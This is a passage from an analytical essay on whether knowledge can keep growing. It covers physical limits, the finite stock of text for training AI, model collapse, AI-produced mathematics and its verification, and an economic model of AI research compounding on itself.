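Physics does guarantee that value has a maximum, if value depends only on the state a society is in. A society limited to 10¹²² bits has at most 2^(10¹²²) possible states, and in any finite set of states, at least one is as good as or better than every other. This is true however people measure value, so changing the scale can't remove the ceiling here, although it did for the error-prone machine.

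But the same argument leaves room for enormous growth. Physics does not prevent the best of these states from being 2^(10¹²²) times as valuable as the worst, which would allow 10¹²² doublings. To conclude that growth must end within 10,000 years, Hanson and Karnofsky also need to claim that no arrangement of a few atoms could be worth more to people than today's whole world. That claim about people's values is very plausible, but it does not follow from Bekenstein's formula.

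Measured growth could also continue without improvement. Economists calculate long-run growth by linking comparisons between neighbouring years. If tastes changed in a cycle, each generation could prefer its own goods to the previous generation's, and measured growth would continue even as society returned to where it had started.

### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has reached nearly all achievable technological capabilities. Its engineers might store almost as many bits per atom as physics allows and waste almost no energy. Any further improvements would be small. This resembles the late stage of the finite-stock model, when A is close to K.

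Maturity in this sense is about what people can do, so reaching it wouldn't complete every kind of knowledge. A mature civilisation could still prove theorems, write music and study its own history until it ran out of energy or memory.

A civilization's economy could keep growing by spreading into space, but not exponentially. If it expanded at the speed of light through evenly distributed matter, its resources would grow with the cube of time. The annual growth rate would be 3 divided by the number of years since the expansion began, or 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000. This growth would eventually stop because the cosmic horizon limits how much matter the civilization could reach.

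Bostrom's definition does not specify how far away maturity is. Physical limits rule out capabilities beyond a certain level, but the best achievable technology might fall well short of it. Nobody knows how to build Lloyd's laptop, for example, and Lloyd doubts that anyone could reach its memory limit.

### How much a distant ceiling matters

If current cosmology is right, culture very probably can't grow without bound in the strict sense. The main uncertainty is whether the density of dark energy will stay constant. Krauss and Starkman think the total would be finite even if that density changed, but they allow that exotic effects of gravity might let information escape into new universes. Physicists also can't be certain about such extremes without a complete theory of quantum gravity, which they lack.

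A ceiling this distant would have almost no effect on growth over the next few centuries. Suppose an economy follows the logistic model, starts out growing 2% a year and has a ceiling 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Its growth rate would fall to 1.8% only when it reached a tenth of the ceiling, about 8,000 years from now. Any slowdown before then would need another explanation, such as harder problems, fewer researchers or a much lower ceiling than physics requires.

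A society with steeply diminishing returns might never come near the physical limit. With constant effort, a β of 3 and a first doubling that takes ten years, its stock of knowledge grows only about 4 × 10¹⁶-fold in 10⁵⁰ years, by which time all the stars that shine today will have burned out.

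## Is AI drawing on a fixed stock of human culture?

The limits set by physics are probably centuries away, but AI developers face a much nearer one. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mainly from text that people have written, and the supply of that text is limited.

### How a language model learns from text

Developers first split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. If "butter" follows "bread and" in 300 of 1,000 passages, the model should end up giving "butter" a probability of about 30%. Predicting text in longer passages takes more than the frequencies of short phrases. For example, predicting the last line of a proof is much easier for a model that has picked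 up some mathematics. People then rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to produce the kind of answers people prefer.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print and libraries, which give people access to what others have written, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information. The price of copper sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out nearly all the detail. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applications. The paper argues that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents, and a later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, repeats that it is a category error to see them as self-motivated agents in the making.

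If this is right, AI could still change culture as much as print did, but people would have to supply the new material. Farrell and colleagues don't rule out artificial systems that explore the world for themselves, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so.

### Tests of imitation and innovation

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, asked people and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a teapot, which has a round base that can be traced; and a stove. On problems of this kind, children aged 3 to 7 chose the useful object 85% of the time, adults 96% and OpenAI's GPT-4 76%. An older OpenAI model scored 9%, far below the 33% expected from guessing. When asked which object goes best with a compass, GPT-4 scored 83%, about the same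 as adults. Yiu and colleagues concluded that the models were good at imitation and worse at innovation.

Choosing from three objects is easier than inventing something, though. *Lomekwi* (2026) cites evidence that children can use a demonstrated tool years before they can invent an equivalent one, so the children's high score doesn't show that they are good inventors.

Another experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes any one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Four-year-olds experimented with the machine and worked out how it behaved. The language models failed even when Yiu and colleagues described what the children had seen.

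Later models did better. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which AI agents reliably found "any" rules but failed on "all" rules, a bias they share with adults. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults and six models choose their own tests on four objects. The table shows how often some of them found both the rule and the right objects.

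| | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 4% | 46% |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. Six adults needed fewer tests on average than GPT-5 to solve the "all" rule (8.5 against 10.4), but Samiei and colleagues picked those six for their perfect scores. The models' results are also weaker evidence than 24 trials per rule would suggest, because those trials consist of six arrangements repeated four times.

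Some of the improvement may come from text the models were trained on. Yiu and colleagues found that models sometimes cited published blicket studies in their answers. Samiei and colleagues renamed the blickets "nexioms" to make the task less familiar, but a model could still have learned from text how to run a careful experiment. Most people learn that from others too. Learners can acquire the ability to investigate something new by imitating their culture, so imitation and innovation are less distinct than the design of these experiments implies.

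Models did much worse on a harder version of the teapot problem. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,000 tasks that require an unusual use of an everyday object, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. The ten models tested often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the part and the property that made it work. Increasing model size soon stopped improving performance, and models that reasoned well were not always the best at finding new uses. A language model helped produce the reference answers, so the scoring may reject some solutions that would work.

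### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates how much public text developers could use. Google's index covered about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about 4 bytes, so the index held roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the researchers estimated 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

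Much of this text is too low in quality to help train models. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, but could also train on the good part several times, which might help as much as having up to five times as much text. After both adjustments, the usable stock was equivalent to about 400 trillion tokens. One of the largest disclosed training sets held 15 trillion tokens, and such sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow from 15 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues' median date for using up the stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

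The date when the text runs out depends much more on demand than on the size of the stock. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock twice as large would last less than ten months longer.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, compared training data to a fossil fuel. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) reports that he spoke of "peak data" at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and that Musk claimed AI training had already used up practically all accumulated human knowledge. Musk's claim was premature if the estimate for 2028 was about right, but outsiders couldn't check it because leading companies did not publish the size of their training sets.

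Human text has since become harder to collect. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block the programs that gather text for AI companies. Many companies now pay for access. News Corp announced deals worth about $400 million, and Reddit receives about $60 million a year for its users' discussions. Lorica's *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (2026) finds that the information still exists but access to it increasingly comes with conditions.

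Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is produced by other models. Infobae names Microsoft's Phi-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models trained this way. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

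Models can also learn through reinforcement learning, in which developers set a goal, let the model attempt it many times, and reinforce whatever worked. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data, as saying that more than half of the company's training work involved this method, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is one supplier's account of its own business, but it suggests that text is no longer developers' main shortage. They now need practice environments, such as a mock banking website, which people also have to build. The manager also saw fundamental limits on how well a model's new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

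### A gain that comes once

The comparison with fossil fuel is misleading in one respect, because training on a textbook doesn't use it up. The benefit of rereading it does run out, though. A model that has already learned algebra gains little from another algebra textbook. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that rereading can never help more than having 3 to 15 times as much text would.

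The essay *Limits to Learning* describes this as a switch from fast learning to slow learning. Imitation is fast because somebody else has already done the trial and error. Once nothing is left to imitate, a learner has to return to trial and error, which is slow because most new things don't work. The essay applies this to both people and machines, and points out that a child prodigy can master existing mathematics quickly without going on to add much to it.

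The finite-stock model describes the catching-up phase if we let A be what an AI system has learned and K be what human culture can teach it. Suppose the system starts at a tenth of K and closes the gap at a rate of 70% a year, while people raise K by 2% a year. A's growth rate is then 630% a year at first, about 4% after five years, and about 2% after ten, the same rate as K. Rapid early progress is therefore poor evidence of how fast a system will improve once it has caught up.

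The example assumes, too strictly, that the system learns only by imitation and that K is fixed apart from what people add. A model trained on text from every field may find connections that no single reader could, as Farrell and colleagues suggest, so a finite library can yield more knowledge than its authors had. But as in Weitzman's model, somebody still has to test whether the connections are any good. Better training methods can also extract more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, partly because newer methods use data more efficiently.

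Text also leaves out a great deal of culture. An apprentice violin maker learns partly by watching and handling wood, and written instructions capture only some of that. Lorica notes that robots had no equivalent of the web to learn from, but that developers have begun to make one from video. One company reported using more than a million hours of human video. Another turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. So even after AI catches up on written culture, it may still have to catch up on skills that people never wrote down.

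### Model collapse

Synthetic data could make the stock worse as well as larger. Suppose a collection has 1,000 recipes, 900 for bread and one each for 100 other dishes. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new recipes at random. Each rare dish should appear once on average, but there is a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance that a given one doesn't appear at all. A second model then learns only from the new recipes, a third only from the second model's recipes, and so on.

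| Generation | Rare dishes left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 3 | 37 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

Bread still makes up about 90% of the recipes on average, because the dishes that survive become more common. Anyone who checked only the proportion of bread would notice nothing wrong. If the process continues long enough, random variation eliminates all but one dish, which has a 90% chance of being bread.

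Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The model first loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. They tested this by training each new version of a small language model on text that the previous version had written in place of Wikipedia articles. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a passage about translations into more than 100 languages. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

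Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. In their experiments, language models got worse when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but not when the models trained on both. In the recipe example, no dish can disappear if the original collection stays in the training set.

They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If each generation replaces the data, every generation adds the same amount to the squared error, so the total grows without limit. If new data is added to the old, the second generation adds a quarter as much error as the first, the third adds a ninth as much, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

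The experiments were small. The largest language model had 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the "original" stories were simple ones that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. Accumulation also didn't preserve everything. Models that generated pictures of faces still produced men and women but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories.

Researchers still disagree about when synthetic data causes model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs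 artificial cases where those assumptions don't hold and collapse is arbitrarily fast.

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the model had got worse, while another said the model had avoided collapse because the error stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues think the catastrophic versions of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

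Judging by the evidence, companies that keep their archives seem unlikely to end up with models that produce nonsense. But an archive can protect only the rare knowledge it already contains. A technique that a few people discover next year will be in the training data only if somebody records it and developers can find the record among the synthetic text.

### Will people's work become more alike?

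Even if the models don't deteriorate, they might narrow what people produce. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations common in their training text and least accurate about rare or new ones, which could push culture towards the average.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 novelists would choose a happy ending, while the other 400 would divide evenly among 40 other endings. Half of the novelists then ask a chatbot and follow its advice, which is always to choose the most common ending. Now 800 novels end happily, and each of the other endings appears five times instead of ten. Variety falls here because the advice consistently favours whatever is already popular, whereas in the recipe example it disappeared by chance. The advice might still improve any one of these novels, so researchers studying homogenisation have to compare whole collections of work rather than judge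 whether AI improved each piece.

A bias of this kind also speeds up model collapse. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next token, and a lower temperature makes the output more predictable. In experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, error grew faster at a low temperature when synthetic text replaced the original text.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that diversity is already declining and cite several studies from 2024. Farrell and colleagues treat whether this will happen as an open question. They note that people had similar worries about markets and bureaucracies, and suggest that developers could build models with different perspectives and let them debate one another. Such variety might help, because in the experiments on group size, culture accumulated more readily in groups that were only partly connected. If most people consult the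 same few models, they may lose some of that separation even if they never meet.

AI could also reduce what people contribute to shared sources. When a programmer asks a question on a public forum, the answer stays there for others to find, but a chatbot's answer is usually not public. Fewer posts alone wouldn't show harm, because many questions on such forums repeat earlier ones and the chatbot may be saving people from asking them again. The loss would be serious if people also posted less about new problems whose solutions are not yet available to any model, such as a fault in software released last week.

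Some of this knowledge would survive in private. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine conversations between people and AI systems to become more valuable as synthetic text spreads, and the companies that run chatbots are well placed to collect them. Their training data could then keep growing while the public stock stagnates. Farrell and colleagues describe a related conflict over money. Distributors want cheap information and producers want to be paid, but each depends on the other. Reddit, for example, keeps the income from licensing discussions that its users wrote. If AI products take away the readers or the income that rewarded people for writing, there may be less new text for anyone to learn from, even though the old text remains.

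## Can AI add to the stock of knowledge on its own?

A language model that only imitates people cannot take culture much further than people already have. But some AI systems now produce strategies and proofs that nobody had written down. If each discovery helped machines make the next, knowledge could keep accumulating without new contributions from people.

### A fourth layer?

Living things have accumulated useful information in three ways. Genes spread over many generations if they help their carriers survive. Learning within a lifetime is faster, but whatever an animal works out alone is lost when it dies. Culture preserves some of that learning, so others can build on it. Machines that discover things for themselves might add a fourth way.

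Some people think such a change could be sudden because our ancestors pulled far ahead of other apes in a short time by evolutionary standards. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues simulated how this could happen. In their model, larger brains hold more knowledge but need more food. If individuals copy accurately, some of them also learn alone, and the environment rewards extra knowledge, then brain size and social learning drive each other upwards. AI might advance suddenly in the same way once developers find the right mix of learning methods.

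The analogy is weak, because the simulated takeoff depends on the resources that brains need. Suppose that a brain needs resources equal to the square of the number of facts it learns, and there are 100 facts to find. One brain that finds them all needs 10,000 units. A hundred brains that find one fact each need only 100 units in total, or 900 if learning to copy the others is equivalent to learning two more facts. Sharing therefore saves most of the resources. But the resources a computer system needs rise roughly in proportion to its size, so a single system could find all 100 facts with 100 units, and it need not die. It still gains from copying what people know, but that can't take it past them.

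A new layer of inheritance need not arrive suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it equals. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007, but that jump did not create a new form of inheritance.

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) argues against a fourth layer, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to quickly and far surpass human ability. Cannell thinks human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat larger and trained for longer. In his view, the great change was language, which let people learn from many lifetimes instead of one, and "that transition only happens once". He expects AI systems to transform the world because they can run faster than people and absorb knowledge indefinitely. But he thinks they speed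 up the third layer without replacing it, because they learn from human culture and add to it.

Critics answer that language transmits only part of what a person knows, whereas engineers can copy everything a trained network has learned. Such copying greatly improves transmission, but so did printing, and few people would count printing as a separate layer.

Researchers who study cultural evolution look for variation, transmission and selection. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used the term "machine culture" in 2023 for culture in which machines generate, transmit and select variants. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives examples of each process: generative models produce new variants, recommendation systems affect who learns from whom, and human preferences influence how the machines develop.

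To be a new layer, AI must do more than take part in these processes. Culture counts as separate from genes because people can keep improving a technique while their genes stay the same. By the same standard, AI would be a new layer if it could generate ideas, test them and build on the successful ones while human knowledge stayed the same. If people have to do any of these steps, their speed limits the whole process.

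### Learning Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, met this standard, but only in the game of Go. It started with the rules and random moves, then improved by playing against itself. In each round, it searched ahead from a position and played the moves that looked best. It then adjusted its neural network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of search. It surpassed the best human players and the earlier AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games.

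Cannell attributes AlphaZero's success at Go to practice rather than superior learning. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Go is also an extremely simple world, because a tiny program can predict exactly what each move will do to the board. A reader pointed out in reply that AI is also superhuman at Dota 2, a far more complicated video game, so complexity alone isn't the obstacle. In both games, though, a computer can determine who won without asking anybody.

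Cook and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of artificial agents that could learn both from their predecessors and by themselves. Skill accumulated, and later generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in one lifetime. This reproduces the ratchet in software, but the researchers supplied the tasks and the scores.

### New results in mathematics

Mathematics resembles a game in that a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language. It also offers many more problems to solve than Go does. That makes it a good place to look for machines that add to knowledge, though early claims that they had done so were unreliable.

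In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful to him but added nothing to the stock of knowledge.

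Better evidence came in 2026, when a group of mathematicians created First Proof, a test of ten research problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In a second round, limited to publicly available models, at least one AI solved six or seven of the ten problems. Scientific American reports that the models also produced "copious amounts of garbage".

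In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already inspired further work. If so, it matters more for accumulation than an isolated answer would, because accumulation depends on later work building on earlier results.

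The ten advances came from an early version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the text the model generated to find them would cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances.

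Successes of this kind usually build on human work. OpenAI also announced a solution to the soficity problem, a question in group theory, but its press release didn't mention two recent papers by human mathematicians that had laid the groundwork. The mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that those papers show people had not reached a stalemate, although he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper. Building on earlier papers doesn't make the result less new, since human mathematicians do the same, but it makes it harder to judge how far the machine could have got alone.

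Announcements also tend to leave out failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in September 2026 that AI had solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems within a fixed budget. Even a success rate this low, about 3%, can produce many results if each attempt is cheap.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model on 372 maths problems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The success rate was about 9% if the partial results among the 372 count as successes. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

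The model apparently had little help. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi quotes a line of the prompt that tells the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is open. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, thinks people should treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

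It is also unclear who chose the questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians thought that some were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have asked. They suggested that the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If they are right, the model was posing problems as well as solving them. This matters because, in Winters and Charbonneau's simulations, culture could keep growing only if its problems grew too.

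OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding it. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts.

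Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but many mistakes may remain because few people had examined the manuscripts by then. The spread of this error also shows how machines that build on their own results can carry mistakes forward. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error.

Specialists disagreed about the quality of the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and that a computer had verified only one. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release marked a new era.

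### What a computer can check

OpenAI published computer-checked proofs for about 42% of the main results. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that rejects a proof unless every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. This removes most of the risk from long chains of results, since a later proof can rely on an earlier one without anyone rereading it.

But Lean can check only the statement someone has written in it. Suppose a programmer wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The statement becomes trivial, because 4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on. Lean would accept a proof of it, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be unproved.

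Milder versions of this problem have already occurred. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the solution's Lean proof doesn't match its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

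Credit for this result is also disputed. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A valid Lean proof can't settle the dispute because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

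In late October OpenAI announced another result, on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. A committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page proof private while they checked it.

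*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University blog, objects that OpenAI proved the wrong kind of existence. OpenAI's proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but it doesn't establish enough about that limit. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes such a proof unless other methods establish the limit's properties. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, adds that the committee's checks mostly confirmed that the Lean code matched the claims in words. The blogger is a severe critic of OpenAI, but the first post's objection is that physicists wanted a different theorem, which doesn't depend on any mistake in the proof.

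### Experiments and judgement

In most fields a computer cannot check even the basic claim. Programmers can run code, but their tests cover only the cases they thought of. Chemists and biologists have to test their claims in a laboratory. If an experiment takes a month and each one depends on the last, researchers can complete only 12 steps a year, however quickly a machine proposes the next. Running many experiments at once helps more with separate questions than with a long chain of dependent ones.

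In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the experimental evidence came at least partly from people, and it is hard to say how much the model added.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested AI on machine-learning research. Their agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a system can carry out research well and still fail to convince the people who know the question best.

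Collaboration may avoid some of these difficulties. Meta says that its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. The mathematicians could judge the work as it developed, which may be why collaboration looks more productive than machines working alone. But because they were involved, the results are weak evidence of what a machine could do without them.

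### Do people take up what machines find?

A discovery that people can learn may outlast the machine that made it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people. Participants chose ten moves through a network whose links each added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. People rarely discover this strategy because they tend to avoid immediate losses.

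Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines practised on 1,000 networks in the time people took to practise on six. Players in later generations saw the scores of members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some might be machines, but not which ones.

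Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy, and in 9 of the 15 populations the strategy survived among people in every later generation. Between 30% and 50% of players in the later generations of the mixed populations could describe the strategy in writing, so they understood what they were doing.

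The benefit may have faded in generations further removed from the machines. In the first generation of learners, players in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than players in human-only ones, and in the last generation they scored about 229 more, although both estimates are imprecise. The strategy can also be stated in three words, "accept losses early", whereas the Yang–Mills proof fills 1,147 pages.

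Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change human culture if it is hard for people to make, possible for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In their simulation, machine discoveries had a lasting effect when learners copied the most successful individuals, but not when they copied at random. Henrich's population model also assumes that learners copy the most successful, and its critics disputed that assumption.

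Go and chess meet all three conditions. Studies that Brinkmann and colleagues cite found that people's Go play improved significantly after AlphaGo, although the changes in opening moves look less strange compared with earlier shifts in fashion. In another study, chess grandmasters applied ideas extracted from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. In both games, players already had the skill to understand a new idea and could see whether it won games.

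Brinkmann and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, performs at a superhuman level but hasn't given biologists new intuitions about folding, though they can still use its predictions. Knowledge of this kind can accumulate without being limited by how much a person can learn, but people would lose it if they lost the machine.

### The queue for checking

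Machines can produce results faster than people can verify them, so if human verification is required, it limits how fast knowledge grows. If experts can check only 1,000 results a year, verified knowledge grows no faster when machines produce 100,000 than when they produce 1,000. This is Weitzman's limit on recombination, with expert attention as the scarce resource.

If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release has one main result, about 216 of the results have no Lean proof. At three hours each, producing those 216 took the equivalent of 27 days of continuous ChatGPT Pro use. If an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take 18 years of expert time.

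People can speed up the review of proofs with money and organisation. A proof usually takes half a year or more to review, according to Scientific American, but the First Proof team paid specialists to meet at Harvard for two days of intensive grading. Specialists who can judge a given result are scarce, though, and one organiser called grading AI-generated solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

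Badly written papers make the queue longer. A senior colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it straight in the bin. OpenAI has promised better explanations in future releases and funding for workshops where mathematicians can study the results.

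Other AI systems could do some of the reviewing if they were reliable enough. ACS reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the release, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". So one of OpenAI's models was wrong, and without a Lean proof somebody would have to work out which. Explaining results may be easier to automate than judging them. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own accounts of the proof.

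Lean removes much of the first kind of checking. If a computer could verify 42% of 100,000 results a year, experts would not have to confirm the logic of those 42,000. Other machines could build on all of them, even if nobody read them. Mathematicians would still have to decide which were worth understanding and check that each theorem meant what its title claimed.

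## Would automated research compound without limit?

A better way to build AI systems might make the AI that found it better at research, unlike a proof in number theory. If AI did AI research, each advance would add to the effort behind the next, and progress would no longer depend on a growing supply of human researchers. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and predicted an "intelligence explosion". Whether he was right depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than further improvements get harder to find.

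### AI labour in the diminishing-returns model

In the diminishing-returns model, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), research effort (L) comes from outside the model. Ord explains how economists adapt it to automated research. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power devoted to research and AI does all of that research, then L = C·A, and the equation becomes:

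dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, A grows exponentially when λ equals β, faster than exponentially when λ is larger, and slower than exponentially when β is larger. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table shows two cases with λ at 1, meaning researchers never duplicate each other's work. The values of β are the estimates for computer chips (0.2) and for the whole American economy (3.1). They are only illustrations, because neither measures how hard it is to improve AI. The last column shows what happens if research effort stays constant instead of growing with A.

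| Doubling of A | β = 0.2, AI labour | β = 3.1, AI labour | β = 3.1, constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 6.9 months | 4.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Third | 4.0 months | 18 years | 74 years |
| Fourth | 2.3 months | 79 years | 630 years |

With β at 0.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 28 months. With β at 3.1, AI labour makes the fourth doubling eight times as fast. Progress still slows in that case, but A grows without limit.

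Some authors write the condition for acceleration as λ/β > 1, which is equivalent because β is positive. This ratio is easier to measure than either number alone because, when a technology improves steadily, it equals the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips these rates were about 35% and 7% a year, so the ratio is about 5 whatever λ is. Duplicated work lowers λ, so it would slow the acceleration without preventing it. If λ were one half, β would be 0.1, and each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, instead of 57% when λ is 1.

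### Estimates for AI software

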